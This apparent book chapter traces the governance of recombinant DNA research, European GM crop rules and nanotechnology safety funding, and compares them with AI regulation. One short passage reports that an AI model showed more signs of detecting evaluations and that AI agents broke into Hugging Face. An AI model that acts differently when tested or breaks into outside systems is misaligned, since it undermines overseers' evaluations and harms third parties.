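The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) spent most of 1975 turning the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines. It grouped experiments by how dangerous it guessed they were and assigned each group a level of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a laboratory with airlocks and protective clothing. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The committee had so little data that it settled many of the levels by vote, which Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, called "scaling conjectural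 hazards by parliamentary procedure".

NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. According to Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, the guidelines bound only researchers funded by NIH, but other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

### Cambridge and the failed bills

That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on recombinant DNA work at the city's universities. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* lists the biologists Maxine Singer and Mark Ptashne as defenders of the research, and George Wald, Ruth Hubbard and Jonathan King as critics. The council asked for a pause in the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents to study them. The panel recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards, which the city wrote into a local law in early 1977. The law does not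 seem to have driven the industry away, since Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

Scientists feared that other cities would write their own rules, and members of Congress wanted a national law. Members introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978, by Fredrickson's count. An early proposal came from the Carter administration, whose officials had concluded that only a law could extend the guidelines to private laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy introduced it and then radically revised it. When scientists read about the heavy penalties in some of the bills, they and their professional societies lobbied hard against them. Two bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through their committees, but Johnson found that no bill reached a floor vote in either chamber.

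In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant DNA research, and another plaintiff sued to block an experiment that NIH had designed to measure the risk. The court allowed that experiment in March 1978. The second suit showed that testing whether something is dangerous can mean making it first, which is also a problem in AI safety research.

### What the experts and the experiments found

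One explanation for what happened next is that scientists learned the risk was smaller than they had feared. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, a review of American crop policy, says that NIH relaxed its rules "in light of improved understanding of the risks".

The molecular biologists who had raised the alarm knew fairly little about epidemics, and Fredrickson regretted that they had not consulted specialists in infection earlier. In June 1977 such specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that researchers used in about 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies. K-12 came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to survive in the gut, make people ill and spread between them. K-12 survived poorly in the gut, and the specialists thought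 that adding a piece of foreign DNA was very unlikely to supply all the abilities it lacked.

Virologists from the United States and Europe met in Ascot, England, in January 1978 and concluded that copying viral DNA in *E. coli* was no more dangerous than handling the virus itself, and usually less so. Many laboratories already handled such viruses under much lighter rules than those for copying their DNA.

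These were expert judgements, and the main experiment took longer. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH used polyoma, a virus that infects mice so easily that even a small amount of live virus could be detected in them. They put polyoma DNA into weakened *E. coli*, then fed the bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. When the DNA was in a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, the mice did not become infected. In a second set of tests, they used a virus that attacks bacteria to carry the DNA. Some preparations with two linked copies could infect injected mice, although far less readily than polyoma itself.

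The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, ran its own test on mouse cells in culture. None of the recombinant molecules tested was as infective as plain polyoma DNA, and most were much less so (Cassata and de Chadarevian 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*).

Critics thought NIH was interpreting these results too favorably. In other NIH-funded studies, weakened strains survived in people longer than expected. Researchers had not yet tested whether K-12 could pass its new genes to the bacteria that make up most of the gut's population. The critics also saw the infected mice as proof that recombinant DNA could carry a virus by a new route. Their objections justified more tests, but none of the results suggested that an epidemic was likely. By 1978 researchers had completed more than 250 recombinant DNA studies without any sign of harm.

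### Patents, insulin and European competitors

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, rejected the idea that evidence settled the matter. The abstract of *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright 2016) attributes the outcome to "the exertion of social interests", including those of governments, companies and scientists. Her 1994 book, *Molecular Politics*, uses archives and interviews from the United States and Britain to compare the struggle over regulation in the two countries. Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the RAC, described in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) how scientists narrowed a broad public argument to technical questions about laboratory safety.

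The Falmouth meeting was important to Wright's case. Participants were fairly sure that K-12 would not cause an epidemic, but some still worried about gene transfer to hardier bacteria and illness among laboratory workers. The public heard mainly that an epidemic was unlikely. The meeting's chairman wrote to Fredrickson on 14 July 1977, and ten days later the *New York Times* ran a piece headed "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All".

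Commercial interest in genetic engineering began very early. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause and three months before Asilomar. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976 to make drugs with it, and in 1978 the company and its academic partners produced human insulin in bacteria. Yi notes that a rival team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the NIH rules in the race to copy the insulin gene. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent engineered organisms.

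Foreign competition was at least as important, and much of it was scientific. When Americans proposed the 1974 pause, some Europeans suspected them of trying to keep a promising technique to themselves. EMBO later used the rivalry to argue for looser American rules. In late 1977 French authorities approved an experiment with adenovirus DNA in a P3 laboratory, when American rules still required P4. John Tooze of EMBO described the European position at an NIH hearing that December, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies that American laboratories could not. Cassata and de Chadarevian conclude that EMBO fundamentally influenced the revision of the guidelines.

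The order of events helps to separate the two explanations.

| Change to the NIH guidelines | New evidence on risk | Commercial and foreign pressure |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979: lower containment; many experiments exempt | Expert meetings at Falmouth (1977) and Ascot (1978) | Genentech founded (1976); French rules looser (1977); insulin made in bacteria (1978) |
| January 1980: lower containment for much K-12 work, with notice only to a local committee | Rowe and Martin's results published (1979) | Companies planning large-scale production |
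| July 1981: K-12 work exempt | EMBO's results reported (February 1980) | Engineered organisms patentable (June 1980) |
| April 1982: rules simplified but still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding | Several more years without known harm | Many new biotechnology companies |

NIH made its first large change before Rowe and Martin published their experiment, so the experiment cannot be the main reason for that change, though the Falmouth and Ascot meetings could be. The later changes followed reassuring experiments. But reassuring evidence and commercial pressure grew together throughout, so the dates are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

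British rules differed noticeably from American ones until about 1978. Scientists in both countries had read the same papers, so evidence alone cannot explain the difference. Britain's review body included representatives of laboratory employees and the public. The British rules then moved closer to the American ones as British officials began to worry about competitiveness.

Wright is therefore probably correct that interests affected how quickly governments relaxed the rules and which doubts they took seriously. But her account underrates how much the evidence mattered. If mice had fallen ill after eating the bacteria, NIH would have struggled to exempt K-12, however much Genentech and the French were doing. Researchers also had non-commercial reasons to want looser rules. They had to ask NIH to approve every change to an experiment, and the 1976 guidelines had no procedure for revision.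 Even David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, proposed in 1981 that the guidelines become voluntary.

### Why Europe became stricter

European biologists had spent the 1970s arguing for looser rules, but by 1999 public trust in safety reviews had fallen and European governments were blocking new GM crops. The main American crops had passed their reviews, and no one had shown that eating them made people ill.

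British ministers had insisted for years that people could safely eat beef from herds with BSE, or mad cow disease. On 20 March 1996 the government admitted that BSE had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people, which went on to kill more than 170 in Britain. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the RAC, contrasted the officials who had reassured people about beef with the scientists of 1974. He wrote that the scientists had strengthened public confidence by raising questions before anyone was hurt.

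Eight months after the BSE announcement, American ships delivered soybeans to Europe that included a GM variety made by Monsanto. The GM beans tolerated a weedkiller, which helped American farmers but gave European shoppers no noticeable benefit. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary beans, so shoppers could not avoid them. British supermarkets had been selling a labelled GM tomato paste since early 1996. It was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well until 1999, when the wider controversy hurt its sales. This suggests that people objected less to the technique than to having a risk imposed on them for someone else's benefit.

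European governments also distrusted the EU's approval procedure. The rules let the European Commission decide when governments could not agree, and in early 1997 it approved a GM maize that most member states opposed. Austria and Luxembourg then banned it. In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his experiments. The Royal Society judged the work flawed, but by then newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein foods".

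The European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had enough votes to block approvals, declared that they would do so until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. Lawyers called this a *de facto* moratorium because no law imposed it. The EU passed a stricter directive in 2001 and labelling rules in 2003, with a threshold of 0.9 per cent for accidental GM content. In May 2004 it approved a GM sweetcorn for import.

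### The Cartagena Protocol and the trade ruling

The Europeans also wanted international law to protect their right to be cautious. In January 2000 governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms such as seeds. Before a country first exports GM seeds for planting, it must ensure that the importing country is informed and consents. The importing government may refuse even when the science is uncertain. Grain exporters won lighter rules for crops meant for food, feed or processing. The protocol took effect in September 2003 and now has more than 170 parties, but the United States has never joined.

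The United States, Canada and Argentina, three large exporters of GM crops, took the EU to the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" in approving GM products between 1999 and 2003, and that six member states had banned approved products without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval. It also declined to apply the Cartagena Protocol because the complaining countries were not parties to it.

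The ruling made little difference to what European farmers grew. They still grow only one GM crop commercially in the EU, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, and most of it is grown in Spain. In 2015 the EU let each government ban cultivation for reasons such as land use or farm policy, and most governments did so for all or part of their territory. The restrictions therefore continued even though governments no longer had to claim that a crop was dangerous.

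European farmers still bought millions of tonnes of GM soya a year to feed their animals, and the labelling law did not cover meat or milk from those animals. The competition view explains this arrangement well. Livestock farmers would have lost a great deal without cheap feed, while few European farmers thought they needed GM seeds, and the leading seller of those seeds was American. The view explains the damage to European companies less well. BASF, a German chemical company, moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012, blaming a lack of acceptance in Europe.

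The EU has started to loosen its rules for newer methods such as gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM laws covered gene-edited plants. The Commission proposed an exemption in 2023, saying that such plants could resist drought and need less pesticide. Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a deal in December 2025. The deal would exempt plants from most of the GM rules if their changes could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding, although seed packets would need a label. Weedkiller-tolerant plants, the type that started the dispute, would not qualify. Opportunity framing has returned for gene editing after about 25 years, while the rules for older GM crops remain.

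### A committee that lasted 45 years

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) outlasted the alarm that led to its creation because it kept taking on other work. NIH founded it in October 1974, and in December 1978 the government added 14 members, six of them from outside biology. By 1982 the committee had little left to do in its original field, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. In 1983 it began preparing to review experiments that put genes into patients, and researchers carried out the first authorised one in 1990.

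NIH's director, Harold Varmus, tried to abolish the committee in 1996. After objections from scientists and others, NIH (1996) proposed to keep it but cut its membership from 25 to 15 and end its power to approve individual experiments. Three years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial, and the committee investigated. It had not prevented his death, but it still had enough expertise to be useful afterwards.

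The committee's end attracted little attention. Hammond (2020), *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, dates it to December 2019, when a successor with a broader remit first met. One talk at that meeting, *The Case for Proactive and Adaptive Consideration of Risks and Benefits* (Oye 2019), was about forecasting the effects of new biotechnologies in general. Local biosafety committees still review experiments at individual institutions, so much of the routine work that began in 1976 continues without a prominent national body.

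NIH's influence had shrunk long before that. It could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, which worked while the government paid for most of the research. According to Walters, federal spending on all American health research rose from $6.8 billion in 1986 to $13.4 billion in 1995, while industry's rose from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion. The federal share of the two combined fell from 52 to 42 per cent.

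Some safety spending went on precautions that soon looked excessive. In the late 1970s, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-risk containment facility that became obsolete within a few years because governments had relaxed the rules. Its planners could hardly have foreseen this, and the facility gave European scientists a place to work in the meantime.

Research on the risks of GM crops had steadier support. A 1990 law required the US Department of Agriculture to spend at least 1 per cent of its biotechnology research money on risk assessment, and Congress raised the minimum to 2 per cent in 2002. The programme usually awards a few million dollars a year, which is small compared with the value of the crops. But unlike a grant made in a moment of alarm, the set-aside rises automatically when the department spends more on developing the technology.

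In Europe, spending on GM safety research grew after the public became alarmed. The European Commission reported putting about €70 million into 81 GM safety projects over the 15 years to 2000, and €200 million into 50 projects between 2001 and 2010, which raised the annual average from under €5 million to €20 million. The later total includes some work on biofuels and other products, so the increase in safety research was probably smaller. The Commission concluded in 2010 that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The EU still kept its strict rules, partly because many objections had never been about toxicity.

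### The three explanations

Downs's cycle fits the American episode quite well. Alarm rose quickly, Congress lost interest once scientists had explained how regulation would burden them, and the RAC survived. But the danger also came to look much smaller, which the cycle does not require. In Europe a focusing event strengthened safety framing, as the cycle view predicts, although the event involved beef rather than the crops covered by the new rules. Baumgartner and Jones's idea of sudden change followed by long stability explains better than the cycle view why those rules lasted for decades, because once the EU had its approval system, governments could block crops by failing to agree.

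Competition affected regulation differently in the two episodes. In the 1970s American and European scientists wanted to do the same experiments, so looser rules on one side put pressure on the other to relax its own. In the 1990s European countries had less to gain from GM crops than the United States did, and they could protect their farmers' choices with strict rules. A government that falls behind in a technology may therefore relax its rules to catch up, or tighten them because it has less to lose.

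The history of genetic engineering offers stronger support than the AI summits for the idea that the first agenda was too narrow. The Asilomar organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and left aside the ethics of genetic engineering, its military uses and corporate power. Yi quotes a participant who later complained that the conference did "little or nothing" about the effects of business-driven biotechnology on universities and society. In Europe, arguments about corporate control and consumer choice returned when GM crops arrived, and critics had to make them through the safety rules because the approval system had no other place for them. This made the rules harder to relax when the safety evidence improved. Officials who planned for nanotechnology a few years later treated GM crops as a warning.

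### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most reassuring evidence of the 1970s concerned one weak strain of bacteria, K-12. Biologists could keep using that strain for years, so a result from 1979 was still useful in 1989. AI developers replace their frontier models within months, so a test of an old model is weak evidence about its more capable successor. Bacteria also cannot recognise a test and change their behaviour, whereas OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its newest model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

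Biologists could also use weakened strains that die outside the laboratory, which limits the damage if one escapes. AI developers have no equally dependable way to make a model useful in a test environment and harmless outside it, as became clear when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. No recombinant DNA experiment caused a comparable incident while governments were relaxing the guidelines, so the RAC never had to decide how to respond to one.

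The analogy with NIH is also misleading, because most frontier AI research takes place in companies that do not depend on public grants. NIH was able to make voluntary principles enforceable conditions of its grants within 16 months of Asilomar, without waiting for Congress. A government that wanted similar control over AI developers would need other leverage, such as a law or a purchasing contract.

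The Cambridge hearings may be a better precedent. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* (2026) presents the historian Luis Campos, who organised a 2025 summit at Asilomar, as a guide to what the hearings suggest for AI. Cambridge residents could question the scientists because the laboratory was in their city, and the council had the authority to stop it. A city can refuse a data centre, but it has no similar control over what a company trains there.

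## Nanotechnology from grey goo to routine regulation

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, a scale at which materials can behave in unusual ways. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick. In the field's early years, some people feared it could end all life. Governments dismissed that scenario within about four years of starting to spend heavily on the technology, then funded two decades of research on more ordinary hazards, such as the effects of very fine particles on factory workers' lungs. Critics of the Bletchley agenda wanted a similar shift in AI, from extinction scenarios to more ordinary harms.

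### Assemblers and grey goo

The American engineer Eric Drexler described the extreme scenario in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build almost any stable structure by placing reactive molecules one at a time. Cells do something similar when they link amino acids into proteins. A single assembler would take far too long to build anything visible, so Drexler proposed that assemblers first build more assemblers.

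In Drexler's example, a machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and each copy does the same. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 68.7 billion machines. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, although Drexler pointed out that they would run out of chemicals long before then. Machines that could feed on living things would have much more to consume. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, defined grey goo as the risk that such machines would quickly convert the natural environment into copies of themselves, and preferred the name "global ecophagy". In 2000, Freitas had calculated that fast replicators would be detectable by their waste heat, while replicators slow enough to avoid immediate detection would need about 20 months to complete the conversion.

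Few officials needed an opinion on any of this until 2000. In January President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates American research in the field. In April *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy. Officials could hardly dismiss Joy as an enemy of technology, since he was the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics posed a danger that nuclear weapons did not, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might be able to make them. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research.

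Congress was considering the initiative's first budget at the time and approved it. Eight agencies received $464 million for 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). But the fear spread. In 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about a swarm of tiny machines that kills people. The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM seeds, called for a moratorium on nanomaterials. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo.

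### How the scenario left the agenda

Drexler's most prominent opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 Smalley raised two objections to assemblers. The first was that an assembler would have to guide several neighbouring atoms at once to control a reaction, and its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in the space. The second was that some atoms would stick to the fingers and could not be released.

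Drexler and Smalley argued in letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published on 1 December 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, and he cited enzymes as evidence that molecular machinery could do precise chemistry. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler wrote that his system would work without water, more like a factory with conveyor belts than a cell. Smalley then turned from the chemistry to its effect on the public, writing, "You and people around you have scared our children."

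Smalley persuaded most chemists and officials, who decided what to fund, but the scientific dispute remained unresolved. He had not shown that every possible assembler would fail, and Drexler had calculations but no working device.

Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which the House had passed by 405 votes to 19. An earlier House version called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final law instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves, a process chemists could already produce. Another clause still addressed the fear of self-replicating machines by including them in a study of responsible development. The National Research Council responded to both requests in 2006, concluding that nobody could reliably predict what Drexler's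 kind of manufacturing would achieve. It suggested supporting experiments that might settle the matter, but agencies funded very little of that work.

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology. In July 2004 the two academies reported that they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating nanomachines were possible. They covered the subject in an annex and devoted the main text to current concerns, especially the free nanoparticles that companies were starting to make. Earlier that month Prince Charles had written that grey goo belonged in science fiction and had asked for more research on ordinary risks.

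By then Drexler had also changed his emphasis. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. A fixed machine could make parts for a larger one, and so on, with people supplying the chemicals and instructions. To live in the wild, a replicator would have to find and digest varied materials, power itself, move around and carry a full set of instructions. Phoenix and Drexler thought somebody would have to design all these abilities on purpose, so they worried much more about deliberate abuse than about an accident.

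They still held that runaway replicators were physically possible. But Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that talk of grey goo had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious matters, including strategic competition. His original warning had made it harder for him to get people to listen to his other concerns.

### Bad science or bad for funding?

One reading of this episode is that experts dropped a weak idea. Nobody had designed, let alone built, a self-copying machine that could survive outdoors. Bacteria have been copying themselves for billions of years without overrunning the planet, because they run short of food and other organisms eat them. The idea's inventor had concluded that an accident was unlikely. More than twenty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler of the kind he described.

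In the second reading, the scenario was rejected because it threatened funding. Smalley had urged Congress to support the initiative in 1999, and frightened voters might have turned against it. Drexler argued in 2004 that the initiative's leaders had used the excitement around his vision, then disowned it when its dangers became embarrassing. The change to the 2003 bill partly supports him, since a feasibility study would have cost very little and scientists had no reason to fear one if the idea was obviously unworkable.

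Officials also held predictions of distant dangers to a much stricter standard than predictions of distant benefits. When Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, he spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube. The Congressional Research Service cited a 2014 forecast by the consultancy Lux Research that nanotechnology products would bring in $4.4 trillion by 2018. The initiative later put the 2017 revenue of American companies doing nanotechnology research at about $42 billion. The two figures measure different things, because Lux counted worldwide sales of anything containing nanotechnology, but the hundredfold gap shows how freely people could define success.

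Scientific objections and interest in funding both help explain why concern about grey goo faded. The objections to accidental grey goo were good, and they would probably have prevailed even if no money had been at stake. But they don't explain why legislators avoided a cheap study, or why agencies neglected the experiments the National Research Council suggested. Interest in the funding probably determined how fast and how completely the subject disappeared. Its disappearance is therefore weak evidence about the long-term risk of molecular manufacturing, which hardly anyone investigated.

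### Paying early to avoid another GM dispute

Officials who rejected grey goo still needed something credible to say about risk. They had just watched European consumers turn against GM crops, and some of the same campaigners were now interested in nanotechnology. In April 2003 Vicki Colvin, who ran a federally funded centre at Rice on nanotechnology and the environment, told a House committee that public opinion of GM crops had gone from "wow" to "yuck", and that nanotechnology could go the same way. She wanted the government to study the risks before products were widespread. This appealed to both environmentalists and companies, who disagreed about almost everything else, because it would give environmentalists research and companies some protection against a backlash.

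This work is usually called environmental, health and safety (EHS) research. According to the White House, federal spending on it was $35 million in 2005 and totaled $254 million from 2005 to 2009. The European Union and its members expected to spend roughly $100 million through 2010, and Asian governments about $65 million over a similar period. The White House concluded that the United States was spending more than everyone else combined. But European researchers published 243 papers on the subject in 2008, almost as many as the Americans' 277, so governments may have been counting their projects differently.

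In Britain, fear of a backlash led to advice on safety but little money for research. The two academies had recommended a dedicated research centre with £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years. The government declined to fund it, and in 2007 its science advisers found that it had spent only about £3 million in five years on research into the toxicology and health and environmental effects of nanomaterials.

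American spending had its critics too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that about 18 per cent of the EHS money reported for 2006 had gone to projects with a different main purpose. Denison (2008), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, welcomed the first federal strategy because it finally described what agencies were doing, listing 246 projects, but thought it lacked key elements of a real strategy.

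In 2006, about 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using "Magic Nano", a spray for sealing glass and tiles, and several went to hospital. The maker withdrew the spray within days, and newspapers called the incident the first nanotechnology accident. Government scientists then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles, and the name was only marketing. The scare soon died down and did not lead to a European ban or anything else on the scale of the GM dispute.

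### The American EHS budget

The National Nanotechnology Initiative has no central fund. Its budget is the sum of what agencies report spending on nanotechnology, so the figures depend on how each agency labels its work. The 2005 EHS figure in the table comes from the White House, and the other figures up to 2016 come from the Congressional Research Service. Figures for later years come from the initiative's annual budget supplements, beginning with the *NNI FY20 Budget Supplement*, which covers 2018.

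| Fiscal year | EHS research ($ million) | Whole initiative ($ million) | EHS share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 35 | 1,200 | 2.9% |
| 2007 | 48.3 | 1,424.1 | 3.4% |
| 2008 | 67.9 | 1,554.5 | 4.4% |
| 2009, without stimulus money | 74.5 | 1,701.5 | 4.4% |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 1,912.8 | 4.7% |
| 2011 | 88.0 | 1,847.3 | 4.8% |
| 2012 | 109.9 | 1,857.3 | 5.9% |
| 2013 | 115.1 | 1,550.2 | 7.4% |
| 2014 | 102.1 | 1,574.3 | 6.5% |
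| 2015 (estimate) | 98.9 | 1,487.8 | 6.6% |
| 2016 (request) | 105.4 | 1,495.3 | 7.0% |
| 2018 | 80.1 | 1,740.9 | 4.6% |
| 2019 | 76.7 | 1,858.3 | 4.1% |
| 2020 (estimate) | 68.2 | 1,839.7 | 3.7% |
| 2021, new label | 102.8 | 2,068.1 | 5.0% |
| 2022 | 51.5 | 2,169.0 | 2.4% |
| 2023 | 52.9 | 2,161.7 | 2.4% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2,248.3 | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 49.1 | 2,122.4 | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | 15.5 | 1,449.1 | 1.1% |

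The table omits 2017, as well as 2006, when agencies combined EHS research with education and ethics. The totals for 2021 and 2022 exclude one biomedical agency's spending, almost all of it on Covid-19. The National Nanotechnology Initiative counted $1.7 billion of that spending in 2021, and including it would cut that year's EHS share from 5.0 to 2.7 per cent.

EHS spending peaked in 2013 at $115.1 million, as did its share of the total, at 7.4 per cent of $1,550.2 million. EHS spending grew by only $5.2 million that year, and its share rose mainly because the total fell by $307 million. Most of that fall came from the Defense Department reporting much less nanotechnology research. With the previous year's total, the share would have been 6.2 per cent.

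Officials also disputed whether this was the right calculation. Celia Merzbacher, a White House science official, argued in EHS Today's *Official* that the whole budget might not be "the right denominator", because much of it funded areas such as nanoelectronics that posed little risk to health. She preferred to compare EHS research with research on nanomaterials. By that measure the share for 2007 was 18.7 per cent instead of 3.4 per cent. The choice of denominator greatly changes the share's level but has less effect on its trend.

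Public controversy peaked around 2003 and 2004, and spending on environmental, health and safety (EHS) research peaked about ten years later. The lag may have occurred because agencies needed time to set up programmes, and because staff on existing programmes ask for them to be renewed. By 2024 annual spending was less than half its 2013 level, even before adjusting for a rise in prices of about a third.

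Some of the fall is only a change of labels. From 2021 the agencies replaced the EHS category with "responsible development", which can also include ethical and social research. The National Science Foundation reported $62.2 million under the new heading in 2021 and $17.3 million in 2022, which explains most of the jump in 2021. The Food and Drug Administration counted all $15.4 million of its nanotechnology spending as EHS in 2019, but in 2024 it put $1.7 million under responsible development and $10.7 million under other headings. The whole category shrank by $22.8 million between those years, so the agency's relabelling could account for almost half of the decline. The cuts at the Environmental Protection Agency were real, since its entire nanotechnology budget fell from $17.7 million in 2010 to $4.3 million in 2024.

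The latest proposal would make much deeper cuts. In the *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (National Science and Technology Council, 2026), the Trump administration requested 32 per cent less for the whole initiative than in 2025, and 68 per cent less for responsible development. It requested no nanotechnology money for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers and had spent about $10 million a year on nanotechnology. Congress sets the actual amounts, which can differ considerably from the requests. For 2011, for instance, the White House sought $117 million for environmental, health and safety research, and agencies spent $88 million.

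### Dialogues, committees and university centres

Governments also tried to coordinate their work. In June 2004, officials from 25 countries and the European Union met in Alexandria, Virginia, for an International Dialogue on Responsible Research and Development of Nanotechnology. They met again in Tokyo in 2006 and in Brussels in 2008, and the Brussels meeting seems to have been the last. Like the AI summits, the dialogues had a different host each time and produced no binding rules.

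Two lower-profile bodies lasted. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up a technical committee in 2005 to agree on terms for nanomaterials and ways of measuring them. In 2006 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, created a Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials. Its members divided up a list of materials already in commercial use, such as carbon nanotubes and nanoscale silver, and tested them for dozens of properties and effects. In 2013 the OECD's council concluded that existing methods for testing chemicals were generally suitable for nanomaterials but needed some adaptation. This gave regulators a reason to extend existing laws instead of writing new ones. The working party has been adapting the test methods since.

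In the United States, much of the research took place in university centres with fixed terms. The National Science Foundation and the Environmental Protection Agency founded two, at Duke University and the University of California, Los Angeles, to study what nanomaterials do in the environment. The first grants totalled about $38 million over five years. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Progress and Plans for NNI Agencies' Environmental, Health, and Safety (EHS) Investments* (2023) lists support for two such centres in the foundation's plans for 2019 and for one in its plans for 2020. Two other centres, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied the social effects of nanotechnology until their funding ended in about 2016. Foundation grants for centres normally run for ten years at most, so the closures did not result from a particular political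 decision, but nothing of similar size replaced the centres.

The research that continued became highly specific. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, federal researchers cut, washed and scratched products containing nanosilver to see what came off, and found bits of plastic but no free silver particles. Others tested 22 commercial sprays, looked for nanomaterials in house dust and measured emissions from 3D printers.

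Some of the work found real hazards. In 2008 British researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation and scarring like that caused by asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. Unlike grey goo, this hazard could be managed with an exposure limit. In 2013 the occupational safety institute recommended a limit of one microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre of workplace air, which factories can meet with enclosures and filters.

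### Rules that arrived after the attention had gone

REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, took effect in 2007. It requires companies to register and supply safety data on the substances they make or import in quantities of at least a tonne a year. The law covered nanomaterials from the start but did not mention them. A company could therefore register a substance in its ordinary form and provide no separate data on a much finer powder, although the powder might behave differently in the body.

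The European Parliament demanded rules specific to nanomaterials in 2009. The European Commission first had to define a nanomaterial, which it did in 2011, and then spent years arguing with governments and industry over what to require. It amended REACH on 3 December 2018, fifteen years after Bush signed the American act. Since January 2020, companies have had to provide safety data and describe the size, shape and surface treatment for each nanoform, or group of similar nanoforms, that they register. Far fewer companies had done so by the deadline than regulators expected.

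European rules for consumer products came sooner. Since 2013 cosmetics makers have had to print "nano" after the names of nanoscale ingredients. In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide, a whitener that contains some nanoparticles, as a food additive, because its scientists could no longer rule out damage to DNA. The American government asked for less. A rule issued by the Environmental Protection Agency in January 2017 required companies to report, once, what they knew about the nanoscale chemicals they made or processed.

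The delay was due at least partly to technical limits rather than neglect. In 2004 regulators had no agreed definition of a nanomaterial and few reliable ways to measure one, so a strict rule would have been hard to obey or enforce. Early funding for environmental, health and safety research paid for the methods that the later rules depend on. Still, nine years passed between the Parliament's demand and the amendment, during which companies sold a great many products containing nanomaterials.

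### What survived, what lapsed and why

Nanotechnology safety work lasted longest in institutions that did not depend on nanotechnology for their existence. Chemical regulators, standards committees and the OECD already had permanent staff and regular business, so they only had to add nanoparticles to their existing work. The dialogues and university centres existed only for nanotechnology, so each needed a new decision to continue. The same pattern appears inside the American initiative. By 2015 it had closed its working groups on global issues and public engagement, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it kept the one on environmental and health effects, which was still operating in 2026.

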